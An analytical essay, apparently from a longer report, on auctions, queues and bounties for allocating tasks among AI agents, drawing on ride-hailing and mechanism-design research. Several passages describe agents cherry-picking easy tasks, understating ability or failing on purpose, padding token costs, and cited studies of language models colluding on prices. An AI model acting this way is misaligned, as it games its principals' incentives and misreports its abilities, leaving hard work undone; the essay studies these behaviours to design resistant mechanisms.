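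They also make earnings very uneven because one driver may get a $75 trip on arrival while another waits an hour for $15. To solve this, Castro and colleagues propose dividing the queue into groups. The app offers a trip to a random driver in the first group and, if that driver refuses, to a random driver in the next group back. In the example, the first group is the driver at the head of the queue, who accepts only $75 trips. The second group is the drivers in positions 180 to 360, who accept lower-paying trips to avoid the rest of the wait.

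Another option, called direct FIFO, starts offering each kind of trip at the position in the queue where drivers begin to want it. In the example, $25 trips would go to position 150 and $15 trips to position 360. Every driver then gets the same payoff, but a driver near the head of the queue can no longer get a short trip, even if it leads home.

| Rule | Trips per minute | Average payoff per driver | Typical spread in payoffs |
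|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order, drivers may refuse | 1 | $0 | $0 |
| Drivers must accept | 8 | $30 | $17 |
| Random offers across the whole queue | 8 | $15 | $22 |
| Random offers, group by group | 8 | $15 | $9 |
| Direct FIFO | 8 | $15 | $0 |

The payoffs are net of waiting costs, and the spread is the standard deviation. Castro and colleagues prove that, in their model, the group-by-group rule completes as many trips as compulsory acceptance would. They also prove that no rule that shows drivers the trip and lets them refuse it freely can bring in more revenue, net of drivers' waiting costs.

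To set the boundaries for the group-by-group rule, however, the company has to know what each trip is worth, how many riders want it and what waiting costs drivers. Random offers across the whole queue require none of this information, so they are easier to apply when nobody knows how hard each task is.

### Testing the queue on real trips

Castro and colleagues then simulated the queue at O'Hare, using fares and destinations from 4.5 million trips between November 2018 and March 2020. They assumed 12 ride requests a minute and riders who cancel after 12 refusals. When the app offered rides to drivers in strict queue order, the number of completed trips soon stopped rising as they added drivers, and net revenue fell to zero. When it offered rides to drivers at random, group by group, it kept matching riders until it ran out of either riders or drivers.

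Offering trips to drivers in strict order could do as well only if riders were far more patient. With ten drivers arriving a minute, riders would have to wait through more than 100 refusals, which takes over 15 minutes.

The simulation used real Chicago trips, but its simulated drivers refused trips as the theory predicts. The data can't show real drivers cherry-picking because they couldn't see destinations in advance at the time. The simulation also left out the roughly 43% of trips with no recorded destination. Many of these were probably long, well-paid trips to the suburbs, and including them would have made strict order look even worse. No company tried the rule on real drivers in this study.

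### Hiding, punishing and pricing

A company could hide the destination until the driver accepts, but experienced drivers often call the rider to ask for it. When hiding it works, drivers' earnings depend more on luck. A driver who has waited two hours may get a $9 trip, and drivers who are unlucky often enough may stop using the app. An AI agent can similarly get around a vague task description by claiming the task, reading the code and then handing the task back.

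Refusal penalties make cherry-picking less worthwhile. Uber and Lyft have sometimes sent drivers to the back of the queue after several refusals. Castro and colleagues think this can improve on plain strict order, but they also show that adding the penalty can't beat random offers by group. The penalty works by making drivers wait again, so it weakens if the queue gets shorter, as the company wants.

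Changing prices addresses the cause more directly. If the best trips in the example paid only $1 more than the next best, a driver would wait just three extra minutes for one, and only the first three drivers would refuse a lesser trip, instead of the first 150. Prices need to make drivers nearly indifferent between trips. But tripling the fare for short trips would put off riders, and companies can't cut drivers' pay on long trips below set rates per mile and minute. A principal that pays AI agents in credit has more freedom to set prices, and an auction can help when the principal doesn't know how much effort each task takes them.

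### From people to AI agents

AI agents have almost the same advantage over a task's difficulty label that surgeons have over the formula. A planner labels a task "medium" from a short description, while an agent that has opened the files may see that it is much easier or harder. If the principal scores agents on success relative to the label, agents gain by choosing tasks that are easier than labeled.

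Difficulty labels are easier to improve for AI tasks than for surgery, because a principal can have twenty copies of a model attempt the same task and count the successes. The success rate also reflects difficulties that the labels miss. Repeated attempts are expensive, so this method suits training and tests better than ordinary work. Training that compares a model's attempts only with other attempts at the same task already adjusts for difficulty this way.

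The report cards sent the sickest patients to better hospitals, which can save lives, but passing a hard task to an identical copy of an AI agent adds no skill. The queue doesn't depend on differences in skill. Castro and colleagues assume that all drivers want the same trips, yet in their model drivers at different places in the queue accept different trips, because those at the back have more waiting to avoid.

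That only works if workers lose something by waiting. If a driver lost 1 cent per minute of waiting instead of 33, it would be worth waiting up to 5,000 minutes, more than three days, for a $75 trip instead of taking a $25 one. An AI agent has no wage to lose elsewhere and may have no reason to avoid waiting. In AI-Work, agents that won no job even got a free training session. A designer who wants random offers to reduce cherry-picking by AI agents would have to make them lose something when they refuse, for example by limiting how many offers each agent gets or by scoring what it finishes per hour.

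Training makes a larger difference. New York could change how it scored surgeons but not their attitude to risk, whereas a developer can train a model to take hard tasks, or accidentally train it to avoid them. A surgeon may do a few hundred operations between reports and learn only roughly which patients help the score. A model trained on many thousands of risk-adjusted results gets a reward each time it picks a task that is easier than its difficulty label indicates, so it could learn to exploit labeling errors that its developers haven't noticed.

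## Auctions that make hard tasks worth taking

Higher pay can draw agents to hard tasks, but the principal has to know how much to offer, and agents have a reason to exaggerate their costs. A truthful mechanism removes that reason by allocating tasks and setting payments so that no agent gains from misreporting its cost or ability.

### Paying the second-lowest bid

In a reverse auction, bidders offer to do work and the lowest or best offer wins. If the winner is paid what it bid, as in AI-Work, every agent has a reason to bid above its cost. In 1961, the economist William Vickrey analysed a different rule, in which the lowest bidder still gets the task but is paid the second-lowest bid.

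Suppose three agents can do a task at costs of 4, 6 and 9, and each bids its cost. The first agent wins, receives the second-lowest bid, 6, and makes a profit of 2. It wouldn't gain by bidding higher, because a bid of 5 would still win and receive 6, and a bid of 7 would lose the task to the second agent. It wouldn't gain by bidding lower either. A bid of 1 would also receive 6, but if a rival had bid 3, the agent would win the task at a price of 3 and lose 1.

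The second agent can win only by bidding below 4, and it would then receive 4 for work that costs it 6. An agent's bid determines whether it wins but not how much it receives, so it should bid its cost, the lowest price at which the work is worth doing.

The principal gets the cheapest agent without knowing anyone's costs, though it pays 2 more than that agent needed. It can also set a reserve price, the most it will pay. With a reserve of 5, the first agent would win and receive 5. With a reserve of 3, no agent would take the task. If the reserve equals the task's value to the principal, the task goes undone only when every agent's cost exceeds that value.

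### Several tasks at once

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule extends this idea to several tasks. It chooses the allocation with the lowest total cost, according to the bids, and pays each agent

(lowest total cost of all the tasks without this agent) − (cost of the other agents' tasks in the chosen allocation).

Suppose the principal needs an easy and a hard task done, and each of three agents has time for only one.

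| Agent | Cost of the easy task | Cost of the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 9 |

A is the cheapest at both tasks. The lowest total cost is 6, with A on the hard task and B on the easy one. Without A, the lowest total would be 10, with B on the hard task and C on the easy one. B's easy task costs 2, so A receives 10 − 2 = 8 and makes a profit of 4. Without B, the lowest total would be 7. A's hard task costs 4, so B receives 7 − 4 = 3 and makes a profit of 1.

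At a flat rate of 8 per task, A would take the easy task, for a profit of 7 instead of the 4 it would make on the hard one. Under VCG, A can still get the easy task by claiming that the hard one costs it 9. The rule then gives the hard task to B, and A receives 10 − 7 = 3 for the easy one, a profit of only 2. As long as the others bid honestly, A's profit is 10 minus the true total cost of the work, whatever A bids, so A does best when that total is as low as possible.

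If agents can take any number of tasks and each agent's total cost is the sum of its costs for the individual tasks, VCG amounts to a separate second-price auction for each task. A would then win both tasks and receive 2 for the easy one and 7 for the hard one.

VCG can become expensive when tasks are worth little separately. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with two tasks that are worth 3 together and nothing alone. Two agents can each do one of them at no cost. The project would be worth nothing if either agent were missing, so each receives 3, and the principal pays 6 for something worth 3. Much software is like this because a feature may not work until every part is finished. Porter and colleagues prove that in such cases no truthful rule can always choose the best allocation without leaving either an agent or the principal with an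 expected loss.

### Truthful rules can be slow

The cheapest allocation may also take a long time. In *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2001, first presented in 1999), Nisan and Ronen asked how close a truthful rule can come to finishing all the tasks as early as possible. In their model, each agent privately knows how long it needs for each task, every task must be assigned, and the job ends when the last agent finishes.

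*Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) contains an example that shows the difficulty. Converted to minutes, the example has ten agents and ten tasks, and each task takes 60 minutes for agent 1 and 61 minutes for any other agent. VCG gives all ten tasks to agent 1, who finishes after 600 minutes, although the team would finish in 61 minutes if each agent took one task.

Nisan and Ronen showed that with n agents, VCG's schedule never takes more than n times as long as the best schedule. They also proved that no truthful rule can guarantee a factor below 2 unless it makes some choices at random, and conjectured that the true limit is n. By 2020, other researchers had raised the proven limit only from 2 to about 3. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács proved the conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023).

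Randomness lowers the best guaranteed factor by only about half. Nisan and Ronen had a randomised rule for two agents with a factor of 1.75, and for two decades no one had ruled out that randomness could keep the factor small for large teams too. In November 2026, Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues proved in *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* that no truthful randomised rule can guarantee a factor below (n + 1)/2. Li proved the same limit, as did Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026) in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*. Li also found a rule that reaches it for seven or more agents. The best guarantee for ten agents is therefore a factor of 10 without randomness and 5.5 with it.

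The 5.5 comes from a simple case in which only agent 1 can do the first of ten tasks, and each of the other nine can be done by either agent 1 or one colleague, with a different colleague for each task. Every task takes an hour, so the team could finish in an hour if agent 1 did only the first task. But a rule that assigned each shared task separately would be choosing between two equally fast agents, and would give agent 1 half of the nine on average, for a total of 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 hours. The hard part of the proofs was showing that truthful rules can't avoid this by assigning all the tasks together.

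These limits concern worst-case delay. Every task still gets done, so they don't undermine auctions as a remedy for neglected work. AI agents have an advantage over the machines in the theory, because an operator may be able to run ten copies of agent 1 at once. Nisan and Ronen also found that a truthful rule can always achieve the best schedule if the principal sees how long each task took before it pays. With many tasks, though, working out that schedule may take far too long.

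### What a low price hides

So far, every agent that takes a task completes it. Suppose instead that success is worth 20 to the principal, agent 1 succeeds with probability 0.9 at a cost of 8, and agent 2 succeeds with probability 0.5 at a cost of 2. The expected surplus is the probability times 20, minus the cost:

- agent 1: 0.9 × 20 − 8 = 10
- agent 2: 0.5 × 20 − 2 = 8

An auction on price alone picks agent 2, the worse choice. The principal could also ask each agent for its probability of success, choose the agent that reports the highest, and pay it a fixed amount if it succeeds. But Porter and colleagues point out that an agent with no costs would then always claim to be certain of success.

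Their solution makes the payment depend on the result. The task goes to the agent with the highest claimed surplus, and the winner receives

(20 if it succeeds, 0 if it fails) − (the best claimed surplus among the other agents).

Agent 1 wins. It receives 20 − 8 = 12 if it succeeds and pays 8 if it fails. Its expected profit is 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 8 − 8 = 2, the difference between the two surpluses.

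Suppose agent 2 claims a success probability of 0.8. Its claimed surplus is then 0.8 × 20 − 2 = 14, so it wins. It receives 10 if it succeeds and pays 10 if it fails, whatever probability it claimed. Because it still succeeds only half the time, its expected profit is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 − 2 = −2.

In effect, agent 1 buys the task for 8 and keeps whatever success is worth. The principal receives 8 whether the work succeeds or fails, and the agent bears all the risk. The agent also has no incentive to claim the task and do nothing, since it would pay 8 for no return. Porter and colleagues say many of their results hold even if agents can fail on purpose.

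The rule also penalizes hiding an ability. If agent 1 claims a probability of 0.5, its claimed surplus falls to 2 and the task goes to agent 2, so agent 1 gives up an expected profit of 2. That loss is enough to deter an agent with a slight reason to hide its ability, but an agent that expects a high score to bring restrictions may have a much stronger reason to hide it.

A truthful bid can still be inaccurate. If agent 2 mistakenly believed its chance of success was 0.8, it would bid the same way as the liar and lose the same 2. Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested on contracts was overconfident, so this could happen often. An outside principal would still collect 10, but a company that owned both agents would bear the loss and get the weaker agent's work.

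*Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014) criticises Porter and colleagues' rule for relying only on the agent's own estimate of its chance of success. Even an honest agent may think it has succeeded when the client thinks it has failed. With AI agents, the principal could replace this estimate with the agent's success rate on randomly assigned tasks of the same kind, and use tests or a separate reviewer to judge success.

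Dependencies between tasks also weaken the incentive to report honestly. In one of Porter and colleagues' examples, an agent never gets to start its task because another agent failed at the step before, yet it still has to pay 2. An agent that suspects another of overstating its ability may therefore gain by misreporting too. Honesty is still the best choice when everyone else is honest, but not always when others misreport.

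### Agents that may not want money

All these results assume that agents try to maximize their profit. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, offered 23 models money for correct answers on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort. The offer had no detectable effect on accuracy. Some tasks left little room for improvement. For example, the models got every addition right without the offer. They solved only a quarter of the Sudokus, but money may not help a model that lacks the ability to solve them.

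*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) similarly found that telling a model how someone will measure its performance has little effect if this only restates a goal it already has. According to the paper, such statements differ from rewards built into the task, and the result doesn't show that incentives in general don't matter. The agents in AI-Work, whose prompts told them to earn as much as they could, did compete on price.

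An agent that gets nothing from being paid has no incentive to bid its actual cost. It could avoid a task it dislikes by bidding far above that cost. A developer could train the agent with its auction profits as the reward. Alternatively, the company that runs the agent, which pays for its tokens and does care about money, could calculate the bids itself from the agent's past costs and success rate. The agent's dislikes would then affect the bid only if they had already affected its record.

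### Fines that agents can't pay

Under Porter and colleagues' rule, agent 1 loses 16 when it fails (the 8 it spent on the work and a fine of 8). But an agent with no money can't pay a fine. If the principal can't collect fines, agent 2's false claim becomes profitable. Agent 2 receives 10 for a success and pays no fine for a failure, so its expected profit is 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3.

The agent's owner could put down a deposit before work starts, which the principal returns if the agent succeeds and keeps if it fails. Agent 1's owner would deposit 8, and agent 2's owner would deposit 10 after the false claim. The deposit ensures that the principal can collect the fine, but it shuts out owners with little cash, even if they have the best agent. It also does nothing when the principal owns the agents, since the fine only moves money between the principal's own accounts. In that case, the penalty has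 to affect something that shapes the agent's behavior, such as its score in training.

Fines can also deter agents that could pay them. Porter and colleagues assume that agents are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average profit. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. All twelve were risk-averse, though the degree varied between developers.

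To see how this affects hard tasks, compare agent 1's contract with one for a harder task that has the same expected profit of 2 and the same value of 20 for success. Suppose a cautious agent counts every loss double.

| | Agent 1's task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Cost of the work | 8 | 2 |
| Best surplus among rivals | 8 | 6 |
| Profit after success | 4 | 12 |
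| Loss after failure | 16 | 8 |
| Expected profit | 2 | 2 |
| Expected profit with losses counted double | 0.4 | −2 |

The cautious agent would accept agent 1's contract and turn down the harder one. The loss after a failure is smaller on the harder task, but failure is five times as likely. An auction that pays agents correctly on average can therefore still leave the hard tasks undone.

An owner with many agents can absorb this risk. Over 100 independent contracts like agent 1's, the owner would expect a profit of 200, with a standard deviation of 60, so an overall loss would be very unlikely. A developer could also change how cautious the agent is. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned one open model towards several levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. They tested this on investments, so the result may not carry over to an agent choosing tasks. They also found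 that reordering the options or adding a clearly worse one changed how strongly models preferred one option to another, so bids could depend on how the principal presents the tasks.

### Refunding the cost of the work

A principal that can check what the work cost doesn't need large fines. Porter and colleagues designed a version for this case, based on a similar rule by Nisan and Ronen. It refunds the worker's actual cost and gives every agent, including those that didn't do the work, a small share of the actual surplus. This suits AI agents well because a principal can often count the tokens they use.

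Suppose each agent's share is a tenth of the surplus. If agent 1 does the task and succeeds, the surplus is 20 − 8 = 12 and each agent receives a bonus of 1.2. If it fails, the surplus is −8 and each agent pays 0.8. Each agent's expected bonus is 1. If agent 2 lied to win the task, its expected bonus would be a tenth of 8, or 0.8, so it does better by letting agent 1 win. Agent 1's largest loss falls from 16 to 0.8.

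The principal now bears most of the risk. It keeps 8 on average, as before, but loses 6.4 when agent 1 fails. An agent that claims the task and does nothing gets no refund, because it has no costs, and no bonus, because it creates no surplus.

But small bonuses are weak incentives. If agent 1 did the task, its expected bonus would be only 0.2 higher than if it left the task to agent 2, so a dislike of the task worth more than 0.2 would lead it to understate its ability. Under the rule with large fines, the dislike would have to be worth more than 2. With a hundred agents, each share would have to be far below a tenth, or the bonuses would exceed the surplus.

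The refund also has to match the true cost. Suppose an agent's provider makes a 30% profit on the tokens it sells and receives a tenth of the surplus as its bonus. Each dollar of needless tokens earns it 30 cents of profit and reduces its bonus by 10 cents, so the provider gains by wasting tokens.

### When every bidder dislikes the same task

In an auction, an agent's dislike of a task works like an extra cost. Take the three agents with costs of 4, 6 and 9, and suppose the first wants another 3 because it dislikes the task. It bids 7, and the second agent wins and receives 7. The task gets done, but at a cost of 6 instead of 4. On a list with flat pay, the first agent would have passed over the task, and nobody would have learned how much more it wanted.

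Competition protects the principal from one agent's high price only if another bidder minds the task less. Suppose the bidders are three copies of one model. The task costs each of them 4, is worth 20 to the principal, and is sure to succeed. All three dislike it enough to want another 8, so they all bid 12, and the principal pays 12 for work that costs 4. If the principal suspects that the price is too high and sets a reserve of 10, nobody does the task.

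Adding models from another family helps, but one such model may not be enough. Suppose the new models don't avoid the task, and doing it costs one of them 5 and another 6.

| Bidders | Bids | Reserve of 20 | Reserve of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 12, 12, 12 | Done for 12 | Not done |
| Two copies and one newcomer | 12, 12, 5 | Done for 12 | Done for 10 |
| One copy and two newcomers | 12, 5, 6 | Done for 6 | Done for 6 |

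A single newcomer wins the task but still receives 12, because the second-lowest bid comes from a copy that dislikes the task. The price falls only when at least two bidders don't share that dislike.

Models from different companies often prefer the same tasks, but Wang and colleagues found several pairs whose rankings of work sectors were almost unrelated or even slightly opposed. A principal could look for such pairs when it chooses bidders, instead of just picking models from different companies. It could also compare the bids with the number of tokens that similar tasks have used. If every copy bids 12 for work that takes 4, the gap suggests that they all dislike the task or have agreed on their bids.

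### Bidders that keep prices high together

Second-price auctions are easy to rig. With costs of 4, 6 and 9 and a reserve of 20, the second and third agents could agree to bid 20. The first agent then receives 20 instead of 6 and can share the extra 14 with them. Neither has a reason to break the agreement during the auction, because taking the task from the first agent would require a bid below 4 and would bring in only 4, which is less than either agent's cost.

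Language models sometimes collude to keep prices high. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), models played buyers and sellers who posted prices to each other. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could talk. Groups of different models weren't always less prone to collude than copies of one model, so mixing model families works better against shared dislikes than against collusion. Oversight by a regulator reduced collusion, while pressure to make more profit increased it. Auctions rely on agents seeking profit, which may also make them more likely to collude.

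*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences in model size did little to prevent collusion either. In one example, a larger model kept its price just below a smaller model's price to avoid a price war. But when researchers explicitly told the models not to collude, prices were 28% to 30% below the study's benchmark. In both studies, the agents set prices in repeated markets, so the results are only indirect evidence about auctions for tasks.

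A principal can apply the same measures to a task auction by keeping bids sealed, stopping bidders from messaging each other and telling them not to collude. A reserve price also limits how far collusion can raise the price. With a reserve of 10, the agreement among the three agents would raise the price only to 10 instead of 20. But as with the three copies, a low reserve can leave a task undone if bids are high for a reason other than collusion.

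### Bundles and compulsory work

A principal can also sell an easy and a hard task together. In the first section's example, each success pays 5, and the agent expects to earn 3.75 from the easy task and −1.5 from the hard one. If it must take both or neither, it takes both, since together they have an expected profit of 2.25. It would still earn more by doing the easy task and neglecting the hard one. To prevent this, the principal could pay 11 if both succeed and nothing otherwise. An agent that attempts both then expects 0.95 × 0.5 × 11 − 5 = 0.225, while one that does only the easy task loses 1.

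Bundling helps most when the principal can't vary the price of each task. If the limit is 10 per task, the three copies that ask for 12 leave the disliked task undone. If the principal adds a task for which they ask 1 and sets a limit of 20 for the pair, one of them will do both for 13. But bundles waste specialised skill. Suppose agent X can do an easy task for 1 and a hard one for 7, and agent Y can do them for 3 and 4. The tasks cost 5 in total if X does the easy one and Y does the hard one, but at least 7 as a bundle, because one agent has to do both.

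If a task still gets no acceptable bid, the principal can assign it, and the risk of being assigned can lead an agent to volunteer. Suppose the three copies face a reserve of 10, and if nobody bids, the principal picks one of them at random and refunds only its cost of 4. Each copy wants 12, so the one picked loses 8, and a one-in-three chance of being picked is an expected loss of about 2.7. A copy that bids 10 when the others don't bid loses only 2.

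However, each copy would rather have another one volunteer, since it then gives up nothing itself. They may all wait, and then the principal has to carry out the threat. Agents also stop bidding what they really want, so the auction is no longer truthful. Penalties for refusing, like those some ride-hailing companies have used, have much the same effect.

Compulsory assignment guarantees that the task goes to an agent, though one that dislikes the work may give up sooner. Agents should still be able to refuse a task they think is harmful, and the principal should check why nobody bid before forcing an agent to do it.

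### Winners that hold up a task

Wicke and colleagues called auctions "an odd approach to task allocation". They objected to the missing rewards and unlimited money in much of the literature, and they raised three other problems. The winner usually has sole rights to the task, even if that agent turns out to be slow. Agents need an accurate idea of what each task is worth to them before they bid. Auctions also commonly sell tasks one at a time as they arrive, so an agent may need a queue for tasks it has won, or the auctioneer has to wait and collect bids.

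They instead proposed rising bounties, as in their ball-fetching simulation, which let several agents pursue the same task at once. To test the effect of exclusive rights, they compared these bounties with an auction-like version in which only one agent could pursue each ball. When conditions in the simulation did not change, agents left almost exactly the same total bounty uncollected under both systems.

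The results differed when some winners were slow. One experiment added two agents that moved at a tenth of the normal speed. The uncollected total was 7,334 with sole rights and 5,625 with open bounties, because sole rights prevented a faster agent from overtaking a slow one that had already claimed a ball. In another experiment, a tenth of new balls became unexpectedly hard for one randomly chosen agent, and the total was 3,762 with sole rights and 3,497 with open bounties. Letting agents abandon their tasks raised the uncollected total from 3,558 to 4,178 in the one setting where it was tested.

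The auction-like version had no prices or payments that depended on bids, so these results are evidence against sole rights, not against second-price auctions. Second-price rules supply the missing rewards, and VCG can auction several tasks together, but both still depend on agents knowing their own costs. An overconfident coding agent that wins a hard task could delay it, much as the slow agents delayed the balls.

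Bounties have a similar problem with timing, because an agent may wait for the reward to grow. Wicke and colleagues worked out when waiting pays for an agent that gets the same task over and over. If the bounty starts at b, grows by r per step, and the task takes m steps, waiting n steps earns

(b + n × r) / (n + m)

per step, compared with b / m for starting at once. Waiting doesn't pay as long as r is at most b / m. In their experiments, b was 100, r was 1 and the longest tasks took about 100 steps. A task that takes ten times as long needs either a bounty that grows a tenth as fast or a starting bounty ten times as high. A principal that underestimates a hard task could therefore raise its bounty too quickly and teach agents to wait.

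Letting several agents work on the same task also costs more when each attempt uses many tokens. An attempt at the hard task costs 4 and succeeds half the time, and success is worth 20, so one attempt has an expected value of 6. If failures are independent, two simultaneous attempts have a 0.75 probability of at least one success and an expected value of 0.75 × 20 − 8 = 7. Starting the second attempt only after the first has failed raises the expected value to 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 9. A principal can get most of that benefit by giving the auction's winner a deadline and auctioning the task again if the winner misses it. Copies of one model may fail for the same reason, so the task should go to a different model in the second auction where possible.

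## Auction systems built for language-model agents

Truthful auctions rely on payments, but some auctions built for language models pay the bidders nothing. They use bids only to match models to jobs, and the models have no more stake in the outcome than the sensors in Smith's Contract Net did. Such a system can route work well and still have no defence against an agent that avoids certain tasks. The risk of cherry-picking depends on who produces the bid, what the winner gains or loses, whether agents can misreport, and what happens to hard tasks.

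### Plans as bids

*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents SALE, a system in which agents bid for a task by writing a short plan for it. The bidders are four sizes of one open model, Qwen3, and the largest costs about seven times as much per token as the smallest. SALE estimates the cost of a bid from the agent's price per token and the length of its plan. It estimates the value from scores that all four agents, including the plan's author, give the plan, and from a statistical measure of how much information the wording carries. The plan with the lowest cost minus value wins provisionally. Agents cheaper than the provisional winner then see plans that won and lost similar auctions, and can submit a better one.

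Alazraki and colleagues tested SALE on search and coding tasks that take people from a few seconds to an hour. The smallest model alone did about 90% as well as the largest on the simplest tasks, but only about 21% as well on the hardest. Compared with giving everything to the largest model, SALE cut that model's workload by 52% and total cost by 35%, and accuracy rose slightly. On the hardest tasks, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.3% for search and from 22.8% to 26.1% for coding. SALE assigns every task to exactly one agent, so no hard task goes unclaimed.

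The winner earns nothing, and Alazraki and colleagues call the system cooperative. An agent that wanted to avoid a task could write a long, weak plan or give its rivals high marks, and the record would look like sensible routing. The stored examples would help it, because they show which plans won the auction rather than which solved the task. With cooperative models, the examples did no visible harm, and accuracy was slightly higher with them than without.

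### Confidence as a bid

Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, use an agent's confidence instead of a plan. A planner splits a question into parts, and each agent rates its chance of getting a part right. Agora corrects that rating using the model's past accuracy and computes the bid itself:

b = p^γ − β × C

Here p is the corrected confidence, C is a cost between 0 and 1 that combines price and speed, and β is the weight on C. The exponent γ, which is at most 1, makes differences between high confidences matter less. Suppose γ is 0.5, a strong agent has p = 0.81 and C = 0.8, and a cheap one has p = 0.64 and C = 0.1. The strong agent wins by 0.82 to 0.79 when β is 0.1, but the cheap one wins by 0.75 to 0.50 when β is 0.5.

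On a set of visual mathematics problems, correcting the models' confidence raised the auction's score from 49.3% to 55.3%. The better model working alone scored 53.3%, so the auction beat it only with the correction.

Agora has no payments, so its rule doesn't make honesty an agent's best strategy, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that it does. Its only protection against false reports is to correct reported confidence using past results, which works as long as an agent misjudges itself in the same way as before. Suppose a model that could do 90% of chemistry tasks starts to report a confidence of 0.3 to avoid them. Agora looks up the past success rate for such low reports and gives the tasks to another agent. It can update the correction from new results, but an agent that never wins a chemistry task won't produce new chemistry results unless Agora assigns it a few of these tasks at random.

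Agora also assigns every part of a question, and some of its routing is clearly specialisation. On questions about scientific papers, one model did most of the searching while another took the harder third of the reasoning, where it scored 64.2 against the first model's 53.2. The principal's settings can undo this specialisation. When Zhou and colleagues raised β from 0.001 to 0.5 on the visual mathematics problems, the cheaper model's share of the work rose from 21.5% to 78.5% and accuracy fell by about four points.

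Misjudged confidence can also make an agent look as if it were avoiding work. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, asked six models to predict their success on 93 real programming problems and then calculated the lowest price at which each should accept a contract. The contract paid only for success and fined failure $2, so with a stated chance of success p, the break-even price was

(cost of tokens + 2 × (1 − p)) / p.

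GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both solved 80.6% of the problems, but GPT-5.2 estimated its chance of success at 63.2% on average, while Gemini estimated its own at 92.9%. Ignoring token costs, those averages imply prices of $1.16 and $0.15. The simulated buyer's maximum price was a random amount up to $1, so GPT-5.2 won only 5.4% of its auctions and Gemini won 84.6%. A manager who saw only the awards might mistake GPT-5.2's low confidence for a dislike of programming. Telling the models how they had done on other problems improved their estimates, but barely narrowed the gap between their profits and those of a bidder with perfect self-knowledge.

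### Truthful clients and trusted agents

*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the concern that agents may "misreport capabilities or selectively serve requests", which is close to a definition of cherry-picking. The system is a double auction, in which both buyers and sellers bid, and it matches many clients with many agents at once. It chooses the matches with the highest total value minus cost and charges each client a VCG payment. If two clients value an agent's only free slot at 10 and 7, and the work costs 2, the first client gets the slot and pays 7, and neither client can gain by misstating its value.

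This result depends on the agents being honest too, which Liu and colleagues assume rather than prove. Their proof of truthfulness covers only the clients. The platform predicts each agent's cost, speed and quality from its record, so an agent can't announce a false cost, but it can change its record. If it does chemistry tasks slowly and badly, the platform will predict worse performance and send it fewer of them. IEMAS also discards any match whose predicted cost exceeds its predicted value. This correctly removes tasks that aren't worth doing, but it would also remove a kind of task that every agent did badly on purpose.

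Liu and colleagues simulated dishonest bidding over 100 rounds, and honest agents earned more than those that always bid high, always bid low or bid at random. All the agents followed fixed scripts, so the simulation didn't test agents that search for a more profitable lie. The paper gives a payment formula only for clients and adds that designers could define similar payments for agents, so it's hard to know what to conclude from the agents' profits. The evidence for efficiency is better. On one set of conversations, IEMAS cut average cost by about a third, mainly by sending follow-up questions to an agent that had already processed the earlier part of the conversation.

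### Agents that bid for profit

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), an agent buys a task in its current state, does one step and sells the result to the next agent. The agent that finishes the task collects the reward. Each agent's profit is what it receives, minus what it paid and what the work cost. A small network attached to the language model learns from these profits how much to bid. The language model only does the work, so any dislike it has of a task can affect the bid only through the results of that work.

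They compared three payment rules:

- *First price.* The buyer pays its own bid, and the seller receives it.
- *Second price.* The buyer pays the second-highest bid, but the seller receives the highest, and the platform covers the difference.
- *Credit-conserving second price.* The buyer pays the second-highest bid, and the seller receives the same amount.

Agents learned to shade their bids only under the first-price rule. Shading means bidding less than the task is worth to the agent, to keep a profit. Under the other two rules, the experimenters made every agent bid its estimated value, so those runs can't show whether agents would have chosen to bid honestly.

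The market failed when only one agent could do a step. Suppose agent A prepares a task at a cost of 0.1, and only agent B can finish it, at a cost of 0.2 and for a reward of 1. The prepared task is worth 0.8 to B, but B has no rival and can buy it for almost nothing. A loses nearly 0.1 each time, so it stops preparing tasks and B has nothing to finish. If agent C could also finish the task, at a cost of 0.3, it would pay up to 0.7, so B would have to bid about 0.7 and A would make a profit of about 0.6. Even with no rival, a far-sighted B would pay A enough to keep it working, but these agents learned to maximize profit one transaction at a time.

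This happened in a simulated translation market with one agent for each step, under both the first-price and the credit-conserving rule. The ordinary second-price rule sustained payments only through subsidies, such as $0.88 on a task worth $1. With two agents per step, two of the four methods for learning to bid worked well under the first-price rule, and with four agents per step, all four methods did. Hard steps are most at risk because few agents can do them, so a hard task can go undone even when the one capable agent is willing to do it.

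The language-model experiments had more competition. In one, two agents competed to search each of four document collections, and a ninth agent wrote the answer. The market answered 73.4% of questions correctly, compared with 48.4% for a single controller using the same model. A larger model working alone reached 78.8% at about ten times the cost. But when the bidding networks were trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, the market's success rate was only 40%. PPO compared each profit with the agent's average past profit. As competition reduced profits, even profitable purchases fell below that average, so agents learned to bid too little for work they could have done at a profit. Group-relative training makes a similar comparison with an average, which can discourage agents from taking hard tasks.

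In an experiment on mathematics problems, an agent proposing to revise an answer had to outbid one proposing to submit it. With the auction, the system solved 74.8% of the problems with an average of 0.28 revisions per problem, compared with 71.8% when it revised every answer twice. Here the bids did direct extra effort to the problems where it was most likely to help.

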